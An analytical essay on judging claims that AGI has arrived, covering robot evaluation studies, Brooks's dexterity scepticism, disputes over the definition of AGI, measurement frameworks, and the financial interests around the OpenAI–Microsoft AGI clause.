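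Small samples also make comparisons between robots unreliable. Suppose one robot succeeds in nine trials out of ten and a rival succeeds in six out of ten. If the two were equally good and had fifteen successes between them, a gap of three or more would still arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time. An enthusiast might call the difference a 50 per cent improvement. A sceptic who called it noise would be nearer the truth, but he should say the same when the robot he dislikes comes second.

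No number of trials can correct for unrepresentative ones. The interval for shirts on a laboratory table applies to shirts on a laboratory table.

### Toyota's blind trials

The Toyota Research Institute (TRI) took more care than most in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which tested whether a robot learns a task better if it has already learned many others. A large behaviour model is a network trained on demonstrations of a wide range of physical tasks. TRI trained several on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, which included more than 500 tasks of its own. It then trained the model further on one task at a time, known as fine-tuning, and compared it with a specialist of the same design trained only on that task.

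The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, model and conditions. The evaluators did not know which model was controlling the robot, and the models were tested in random order. Before each trial, the evaluator rearranged the objects until the live camera picture matched an image of the intended starting position.

These precautions matter because evaluators decided when to end each real-world run. An evaluator who hoped one model would win might, without noticing, give it a few more seconds to recover or put the apple slightly closer to its gripper. Other staff rechecked about 27 per cent of the recorded trials and disagreed with the original verdict of success or failure in 2.3 per cent of them.

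The table shows how often the fine-tuned model did significantly better than the specialist. "Changed conditions" means the team altered something, such as the objects or the robot's workstation.

| Tasks | Normal conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, real robots | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Familiar, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| New and simple, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and complex, real robots | 2 of 5 | not tested |
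| New and complex, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The fine-tuned model did better in every comparison where the TRI team pooled the tasks. It also needed fewer demonstrations to learn. In setting a breakfast table, it beat the specialist after training on 15 per cent of the task's demonstrations, while the specialist trained on all of them and never succeeded. Its advantage on the familiar simulated tasks grew when conditions changed, as one would expect if broad training teaches something general.

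But most of these results concern a model with extra training on the task. Without it, the broadly trained model was indistinguishable from a specialist in five of eight comparisons on a real robot and worse in the other three. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have held this model back. It also left this model out of the comparison with specialists on the new tasks, because nobody expected it to succeed without extra training. A separate experiment on five simulated tasks included models without extra training, but the team reported only how much of each task they completed, not how often they finished. People who see a "generalist" robot probably imagine that it can do an unfamiliar job straight away, but TRI's study offers little evidence of that.

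The team reports poor results as well as good ones. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded only a third of the time, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot did not move away from its starting position. The team also warns against reading much into the success rates. It made the tasks hard enough to aim for a rate of about 50 per cent, because a comparison is most informative when neither model nearly always succeeds or fails. Quoting one of these figures as a measure of how good robots are would therefore be a mistake, whether the writer is optimistic or sceptical about progress.

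Blind testing kept the team's hopes from influencing the scores, but the team still chose the tasks. It also tested only one trained copy of each model, so part of any difference in scores may be due to luck in training.

### RoboArena

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let many evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks. They all used the same type of robot, a single arm with a two-fingered gripper. Each evaluator invented a task, arranged a scene and ran two models one after the other without knowing which they were. The evaluator then scored each model's progress from 0 to 100, chose the better one and explained why. The project collected 612 of these comparisons. Evaluators also ran the other five models on each task, for 4,284 trials in all.

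The models handled new camera angles, lighting and backgrounds well. They were fairly reliable at picking up, pushing, opening and closing things. They did worse with tools, cloth and instructions that had several steps, and sometimes they froze. Folding was one of the persistent difficulties, although it looks convincing in videos of robots trained to do it. Atreya and colleagues conclude that "substantial work remains" before robots are reliable and general.

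RoboArena also compared its rankings with those from a conventional test, which gave each model 44 trials across 17 tasks. RoboArena's rankings were much closer to the ranking based on all 4,284 trials. This comparison somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full ranking used the same tasks and scenes as its pairwise comparisons. Still, the conventional test averaged fewer than three trials per task, which is very little evidence about a model that is supposed to be general.

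The organisers also had an interest in the outcome. Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, who worked on RoboArena, had helped to develop the method behind the model that performed best. The double-blind design addresses that concern well, but it protects less well against deliberate cheating, which the 2025 paper listed as something the team had not studied. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, Pertsch (2026) announced in June that the maintainers had found some evidence of manipulation, partly thanks to reports from other roboticists, and had taken steps to protect the benchmark.

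Few robot models face even this much scrutiny. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, robotics still has no equivalent of the public arena where chatbots compete, partly because of the cost of running the tests.

Researchers often use standard benchmarks instead, but these have problems too. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) object that people routinely treat a score from one fixed set-up as evidence of general skill. They used a small network with no component for reading instructions to show that a model can do well on LIBERO, a popular benchmark, by taking shortcuts. If a robot can pass a test without reading the instructions, its score is poor evidence that it understands them.

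### Brooks's case against humanoid dexterity

The careful trials support the modest conclusion that broad training helps robots learn new tasks but has not yet made them reliable. Sceptics often go further and argue that robots will remain clumsy for a long time. Scientific American reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that the problem would be solved in a few years. Six months later Brooks wrote that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

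Brooks points out that engineers shaped the data behind machine learning's successes in speech, images and language, although people describe these systems as having learned everything from raw data. Speech recognition programs, for example, usually receive sound already cut into short frames and divided into frequency bands. This processing grew out of decades of work on telephones, in which engineers learned what a listener needs to hear. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

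People rely heavily on touch when they use their hands. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In a video Brooks describes, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles and drops matches and takes about four times as long. Yet the companies Figure and Tesla had announced plans to train humanoids mainly on videos of people at work. Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data. He also thinks they are teaching the wrong thing, because their robots learn to react to what they sense at each moment, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

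Brooks's argument makes it plausible that video alone won't be enough, but the match experiment is less decisive than it first appears. Without feeling in her fingertips, the woman was slow and clumsy but still lit the match, though she could feel forces through the rest of her hand and arm. TRI's models had no sense of touch. They worked from language, camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and they still managed parts of jobs such as slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. Their success rates on these jobs were low, which fits Brooks's view, but his opponents can point out that the models could do any of this without touch.

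Brooks's own example of language models raises a larger problem. Most researchers had expected that a machine would need some experience of the physical world to use language well. Language models did without it, which Brooks says surprised him too. The researchers had wrongly assumed that a machine must need whatever people need, which is step 2 of the argument from narrow success. A sceptic makes the same assumption if he concludes that robots need a human-like sense of touch because human hands have one.

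Brooks has a stake in the debate, which he discloses. His company Robust.AI makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over. The company has republished his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* on its website. He also has experience that few other critics can match. He began building humanoids in 1992, and his firms have sold 55 million cleaning robots and thousands of humanoids with arms but no legs.

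Brooks's forecasts deserve the same scrutiny as the companies' videos. He predicts that usable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Self-driving cars have the longest record of public forecasts of any kind of robot. Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made about them by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. Although he chose the list himself, it is still remarkable that all eighteen were too optimistic.

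Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was nevertheless running driverless taxis in five American cities by the end of 2025. An outside estimate that August put its fleet at about 1,800 cars. The company planned to reach ten cities in 2026, and in the summer Brooks expected it to succeed. He also wrote that Waymo had cut back its freeway driving in May after safety incidents, and that its cars had caused hours of traffic jams in San Francisco on 4 July. Zoox, Amazon's rival service, was much smaller.

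People still help Waymo's cars remotely. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars passed more than 7,000 dead signals, but they sent so many requests for human confirmation that replies were delayed and cars blocked junctions. Whether predictions about driverless cars were right depends partly on whether a service with this kind of help counts as driverless.

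On 1 January 2018, Brooks predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points would not come to a major American city before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like this, but he did not count his prediction as wrong, because humans could step in and the cars did not always stop where he wanted.

In 2026 he relaxed his standard for another forecast, that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He now counts services with remote helpers, which makes that forecast easier to refute. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 forecast, he could defend it only by pointing to the restrictions on where passengers get in and out. Without that defence, he would have been about eight years too pessimistic.

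Most of his 2018 forecasts also take the form "no earlier than". They can fail only if something happens too soon, so a technology that never arrives counts as a success for him. He was much closer than the executives on the speed of the rollout, and he has published his results every year, which few of them have done. But his scorecard is more useful for detecting excessive pessimism than for estimating how late a technology will be.

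The history of driverless cars gives reason to expect a long delay between a good demonstration and a reliable service, but not to expect that machines will never gain a skill they lack today.

### Does AGI need hands?

Even if Brooks is right about dexterity, that would mean AGI is far off only if AGI has to do physical work. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can learn, which seems to include buttoning a shirt. Others use the term for a system that can do whatever a person can do at a computer.

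Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI within five years, and then learns that today's robots cannot button a shirt. Suppose also that she defines AGI as having to do physical work. She might then give robots this clumsy a probability of 0.3 if AGI is that close and 0.95 if it is not, and her estimate should fall to about 7 per cent. If AGI only has to work at a computer, clumsy robots are nearly as likely either way, say 0.9 against 0.95, and her estimate should fall only to about 19 per cent. The probabilities are invented, but the difference between the two estimates comes from the definition of AGI.

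Some philosophers and AI researchers believe that real understanding requires a body. On that view, robots' clumsiness would also count against an AGI that works only on a computer. The success of language models makes this view harder to defend, at least for the kinds of understanding that people can test in writing.

Researchers can also test whether a failure is due to the robot's body or its software by having a person operate the robot remotely. If a robot fails to button a shirt and the operator can't do it either, the hand is probably at fault, and the failure is weak evidence about the model's intelligence. If she does it easily through the same cameras and grippers, the model is missing something that she has. Remote operation is misleading when a company presents it as autonomy, but it is a good control experiment when it is disclosed.

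## Has the definition of general intelligence been moved to suit the conclusion?

Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion for success after seeing the result. In arguments about AGI, the accusation usually comes from enthusiasts, who say that sceptics ask more of machines after each advance. But enthusiasts also move the goalposts if they lower the criterion until the latest model meets it. Either charge is hard to prove, because it requires showing that the person had a criterion to begin with and then changed it.

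### Declaring that AGI is here

At the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that its contract with Microsoft no longer depended on the term, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. Four days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026).

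A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a scholarly body with its own conference and journal, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game to Nils Nilsson's employment test of whether a machine could do the jobs people are paid to do. Its only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting Astra with a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, because a more capable OpenAI model had produced it.

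Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year. According to R&D World, he said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected AI to be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer within a couple of years. This description is clear enough to compare with Astra's results. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate a multi-step workflow. Both tests may be harder than ordinary office work, but 41.4 per cent is hard to reconcile with "almost any" task.

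By the launch his criterion was looser. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the announcement, he said that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt. He also expected most people's threshold for AGI to fall somewhere around the previous model, Astra or the next one, a range so wide that his prediction would be hard to prove wrong.

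OpenAI's charter has long defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company has its own benchmark for such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch material left GDPval out. A GDPval score would have been more relevant to the charter's definition than a score on small puzzle games, though the omission doesn't show that Astra did badly on it.

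Huang had already announced AGI before his September post. Earlier in 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it existed, using a working definition that R&D World describes as modest. An AI agent would qualify if it created an app that briefly went viral and was worth a billion dollars, even if the app then "kind of dies away". He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. One hit app would be weak evidence of general ability, since thousands of agents might try and only the lucky one would make the news. If AGI already existed in the spring, it can't have arrived with Astra in September. Huang must have either adopted a stricter criterion without stating it or announced the same arrival twice.

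People can also change the label without making a new claim. On their companies' earnings calls that autumn, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said "super intelligence" where they used to say "AI", according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. About a month earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to make the same change. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI". Musk's post about the Riemann hypothesis is harder to interpret because by November he was already using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

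### When a solved task stops counting

Sceptics usually move the definition the other way, making it harder to meet. People stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, which researchers call the AI effect. Chess is the standard example. People stopped treating it as a test of thinking once programs could play well by searching through moves.

Something similar happened to the Turing test. In 1950 Turing proposed asking whether a machine could pass as a person in a typed conversation, because he considered "Can machines think?" too vague to answer. In March 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego found that people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time. They judged the actual humans to be human much less often, according to Erika Johnson, who writes for the university. By then many critics no longer accepted the test.

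In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give a reason to doubt the Turing test that does not depend on GPT-4.5. Eugene Goostman, a much older chatbot, reportedly passed the test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. Nobody thinks Goostman was intelligent, so its success showed that the test, at least as people were running it, was too easy.

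Raising a criterion is legitimate when a success exposes a flaw in the old test. The clearest sign of a flaw is that a system passes although both sides agree it lacks the ability in question. This happened with Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, and with the chatbot Eugene Goostman. GPT-4.5 is a different case because whether it has general intelligence is the point in dispute. A critic who says the Turing test must be worthless because GPT-4.5 passed it is assuming his conclusion, though he can fairly repeat the complaint if he made it about Goostman years earlier. Goostman's success is a reason to use expert judges and longer conversations, but not to switch to a different test, such as whether the machine can drive a car.

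Lowering a criterion can also be legitimate, because a test of general intelligence is too strict if people who plainly have it fail. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was also very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right about both. But no single person has all human cognitive capabilities either, and anyone who looks long enough for a silly failure will nearly always find one.

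Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do, though it works faster. If that is meant as an objection to calling Astra AGI, it sets the criterion above human level, because a machine exactly as capable as Goertzel would also do nothing he couldn't. He also complained that Astra lacks a creative spark, which is a better objection but hard to test.

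### The exchange in Nature

The most careful argument about whether AGI has arrived took place in the journal *Nature* in 2026, months before Astra. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego argued that language models already have human-level general intelligence. In Erika Johnson's account, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. General intelligence consists of breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each.
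2. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
3. We can judge machines as we judge people, by increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest level is ordinary conversation. The next is expert work, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is making revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever do.
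4. The leading models have reached the first two levels.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models have it too.

Chen and his colleagues also answer the common objections that models make things up and that they have no bodies. They reply that people have false memories too, and that Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without anyone thinking him less intelligent for it.

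Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, then published a longer version of their argument:

1. AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones.
2. Benchmarks test narrow skills, and developers can train models on similar material, so high scores don't establish that competence.
3. Different processes can produce the same answers, so behaviour alone doesn't establish it either.
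4. Outside the tests, AI can reliably do only a small part of most jobs and has brought little economic benefit.
5. So the claim that AGI has arrived depends on a weaker definition.

The reply's second step is its strongest because it undermines the third step of Chen's argument. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember last week's conversation and learn a new job over a few months. But as with the robot that folds a shirt, we can't assume that a machine's other abilities match its olympiad performance, so we have to test each one separately.

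The third step goes too far. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs they had not seen before. We don't credit the pigeons with flexible reasoning, but we know they lack it from how they behave in other situations. The reply's best modern example also relies on behaviour. People and language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings, but the models were confident in cases where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Both examples show that the original test was too narrow and that a wider test of behaviour can reveal the difference.

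The economic evidence in the fourth step was already ageing when the reply appeared. The two studies of jobs date from 2023, and the productivity figure, a rise of no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, is an economist's forecast of AI's effect. Neither is much evidence about the models of 2026. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues also object to defining AGI by its economic value, so weak economic results can be only indirect evidence against AGI. Firms may be slow to adopt a capable system because of cost, regulation or habit.

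Chen and his colleagues complain that industry leaders expect perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries from machines, which nobody requires of an ordinary person. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer a critic who asks only for the kind of learning that every new employee manages. The two sides could make more progress by agreeing on a test of that kind of learning than by disputing what exam results imply.

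The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) notes that Chen and his colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters if "general intelligence" means the range of things one person can do and "AGI" means the range that people in general can do. A system could match a typical adult and still be unable to do most of the jobs in OpenAI's charter, because a typical adult can't do most of them either.

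### Was there one original definition?

Quattrociocchi and his colleagues say that early researchers understood AGI in much the same way for years, until others weakened the term. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes two early definitions. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term in 1997, applied it to systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence at almost any stage of an operation. In a 2007 book, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin require a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve a variety of complex problems, and the ability to learn to solve problems the system did not know about when it was created.

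In the same year Shane Legg, who had suggested the book's title, and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues cite it in support of their claim. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of the weight.

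The formula supports the reply in one respect. An agent can score well only by succeeding in a great many environments, so a brilliant specialist scores low. But the formula sets no threshold for AGI, and no general method exists for calculating K, so nobody can work out a real model's score. The score also depends only on the rewards an agent earns, not on how it earns them, so this definition doesn't support the view that behaviour is not enough.

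The claim that the term had a stable original meaning is half right. Early definitions required breadth and usually learning, and a list of benchmark scores doesn't show either. But they differed on how much was enough, and Gubrud was already thinking about the work people do long before AI companies had commercial reasons to. Even "intelligence" had no settled meaning. According to Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Legg and Hutter collected 70-odd definitions of it and found that no two quite agreed. Under the original wording of Goertzel and Pennachin's definition, a generous reader could say that today's models qualify, and a strict reader could say that they fail on learning.

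### Three attempts to fix the criterion

Since 2023 several groups have tried to replace these phrases with something people can measure. The table compares three of them.

| Framework | What it counts | Comparison group | Choice its authors could bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Breadth of tasks and level of performance | Skilled adults | Which tasks make a system "general" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Ten cognitive abilities, combined into one percentage | A well-educated adult | How much each ability weighs |
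| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Ten cognitive faculties, reported separately | Adults who finished secondary school | Which tasks represent each faculty |

Levels of AGI, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats performance and generality as separate scales, as Musser did. The performance scale runs from "emerging" through "competent", which means at least as good as the median skilled adult, to "superhuman". The paper classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI". The scheme avoids a single threshold for AGI, but two people can quote it correctly while one calls a chatbot a kind of AGI and the other says the same chatbot is at the lowest grade on the scale.

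Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the 2025 definition with about thirty others, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. It uses ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, memory and speed, and each is worth 10 per cent of the score. They scored GPT-4 at 27 per cent and GPT-5 at just under 60. A single percentage is easy to track over time, but a system that had every other ability and could not store new memories would score 90 per cent and appear close to general intelligence.

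Burnell and colleagues, who included Morris and Legg, all worked at Google DeepMind when they wrote their framework. The framework lists ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the system tasks it has not seen before, have an independent party check the tasks and results, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of people. They would then report the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty.

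Suppose a system beats 95 per cent of people on nine of the ten faculties but only 10 per cent on learning. Its average is 86.5, it is above the human median on nine faculties, and its lowest score is 10. An enthusiast can quote the average and a sceptic the lowest score. Publishing all ten results lets readers see that selection. But Burnell and colleagues note that there are many ways to combine the tasks within a faculty into one score, so the same kind of selection can happen within each faculty, where fewer readers will see it.

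They also recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and admit that a model's apparent intelligence will then depend on the harness around it. On that approach, Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features would count for more than its 62.7 per cent without them. They do not say which profile would amount to AGI, only that a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties is likely to succeed in many real-world settings.

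When the framework was published in March 2026, researchers lacked good tests for much of it, especially attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Chen's critics also have their best case on learning. People who say that a current model already meets the framework, or clearly can't, are therefore guessing about some of the faculties they disagree about most.

### Was the criterion written down before the result?

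To check whether someone has moved the goalposts, a reader can look for a dated statement from before the result that says which abilities count, how well a system must perform and under what conditions. If the person later changed the criterion, the reader can ask for a case that shows the old one was faulty, such as a chatbot like Eugene Goostman passing it or a capable human failing it.

OpenAI published the definition in its charter years before Astra, so it was not written to suit Astra. But the launch gave no direct evidence on whether Astra met the definition, and Brockman did not mention it in his statements. Marcus had also committed to a standard beforehand, a list of ten tasks for AI that he wrote with the policy researcher Miles Brundage and cited in his reply to Huang.

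The test gives a mixed result for Chen and his colleagues. Models had already reached their first two levels of evidence when they described them, so those levels were not predictions that could fail. But they described the third level, revolutionary discoveries, months before Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof is a fair test of that level, as far as one result with a human guide can be. Someone who accepted the level in February and dismissed it in December would have to explain what they had learned about it from the proof.

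A definition that comes first in an article may still have been chosen after the author saw the results. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* begins by defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. It then describes how Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 handled a series of challenges, and concludes that the model is "almost" AGI. This is far more informative than "AGI has arrived", because readers can check the verdict against the definition and disagree. But the author had already used the model a good deal before he wrote the post. If he applies the same definition, word for word, to the next model, he will have chosen it before seeing that model's results.

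## Who gains from which answer, and does a motive count against a claim?

Jensen Huang sells the chips that most AI models run on, so he had a commercial reason to announce that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, who disputed the announcement, has spent years building a reputation as a critic of such claims. Neither fact shows who was right. But most people can't test an AI model themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust people who say they have, and it helps to know what those people would gain.

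### Interests on every side

Most of the groups in the debate could gain from either answer:

| Group | Could gain if people think AGI is near | Could gain if people think AGI is far off |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors | Funding and customers | Lighter regulation |
| Staff with shares | A higher share price | Less public hostility to their work |
| Safety organisations and their funders | Donations and political attention | Relief from a danger they fear |
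| Academics with rival methods | More money for AI in general | More money for their own approach |
| Professional sceptics | More demand for a dissenting voice | A reputation for having been right |
| People who fear AGI | Support for precautions | Peace of mind |

Developers have the most money at stake. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle planned to spend over $700 billion in a single year, mostly to train and run AI models, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Investors are more likely to pay for this if they expect it to lead to something like AGI. An executive who benefits from that expectation may still want legislators to think of his models as ordinary software, so we can't predict what he will say from his job alone, without knowing whom he is talking to.

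Staff often own part of the company whose progress they describe. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders in court of neglecting its charitable mission to enrich themselves with stakes worth billions. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk supported the plan for a for-profit company and sued too late, so we can't infer from the verdict whether the stakes affected anyone's judgement. Musk also had an interest, since his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

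Yann LeCun, who mocked Musk's claim about superintelligence, also has a financial interest, but in the opposite answer. After leaving Meta he founded AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. If investors became convinced that language models lead to AGI, he would find it harder to raise money.

A charity that works to prevent AI disasters will raise money more easily if donors think the danger is close. Yet its staff would face the same danger as everyone else, so many of them presumably hope they are wrong. The wish not to believe in a danger is probably the most common interest of all, and it doesn't appear in any declaration of financial interests. A student halfway through a translation degree has a reason to hope that machines will stop improving. Engelmann's experiments found a reluctance to recognise threats, which could also affect how people judge news about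 AI.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract under which the word "AGI" was worth a great deal of money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). In return it got commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but would lose them if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's 2019 announcement spoke of licensing "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause through the companies' later statements:

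| Date | How the companies would decide | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter defined AGI in general terms | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Shared revenue, exclusivity and research secrets |
| April 2026 | No test | Nothing in the published terms |

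OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, while Microsoft had a reason to want the declaration delayed. Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism, but the company was so far behind in AI in 2019 that it agreed anyway.

The charter's definition, based on economically valuable work, was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars. The Daily Star asks how anyone could measure such work without first deploying the system, and points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. The 2023 agreement added a requirement, The Decoder reported, that AGI be able to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

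This test protected Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI had systems able to generate the money investors were owed. But it was a poor test of general intelligence. A very profitable narrow product might have passed, while a system with the full range of human abilities might have failed if cheap competitors kept its price down. The test was also less objective than it looked. The systems only had to be *capable* of generating the money, and OpenAI might have argued from a sales forecast that they were.

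A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, raised at Musk's trial, set a target return of $92 billion on the company's $13 billion investment. According to California Insider, the target was to rise with inflation and by a further 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Musk's lawyer noted that these increases would more than double the target in under four years. If the threshold for AGI was tied to targets like this one, it would have risen every year for reasons unrelated to AI.

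Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, writes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration based on one high-performing model. The worry may have been reasonable, since Futurism reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. Under the charter's definition, that would have meant inferring general ability from a narrow success. However, Futurism's report relies on unnamed sources, and the executives did not go through with the idea.

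In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but the two companies would stop sharing revenue once the panel confirmed it. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early but apparently not too late. This was sensible because OpenAI was the company with a reason to declare AGI early.

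In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI still said these terms had not changed. Two months later they dropped the test. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Decoder both took this to mean that the clause no longer applied.

OpenAI never declared AGI while doing so could have saved it money. About four months after the clause ended, Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, so he can't have been trying to escape the contract. He may still have had other reasons to exaggerate, such as impressing customers and investors. Microsoft now profits from OpenAI mainly as a large shareholder, with a stake worth about $135 billion in October 2025, so it no longer has the same reason to object if OpenAI claims AGI too soon.

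### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, published the essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. Timelines are estimates of when AGI will arrive. She argued that social and financial pressures were making these estimates too short.

Her first argument was that entrepreneurs who are optimistic about their projects raise more money, and that AI projects matter more if AGI is close. She gave the example of the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that scientists would simulate a human brain by 2019. His Human Brain Project won, by her figure, €1.3 billion from the European Union, and many people considered it a failure by 2013.

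Fear of a rival can have the same effect. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build intelligent machines, and American companies and the Defense Department started programmes in response. Taylor quotes a 1992 New York Times article in which some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to win government support.

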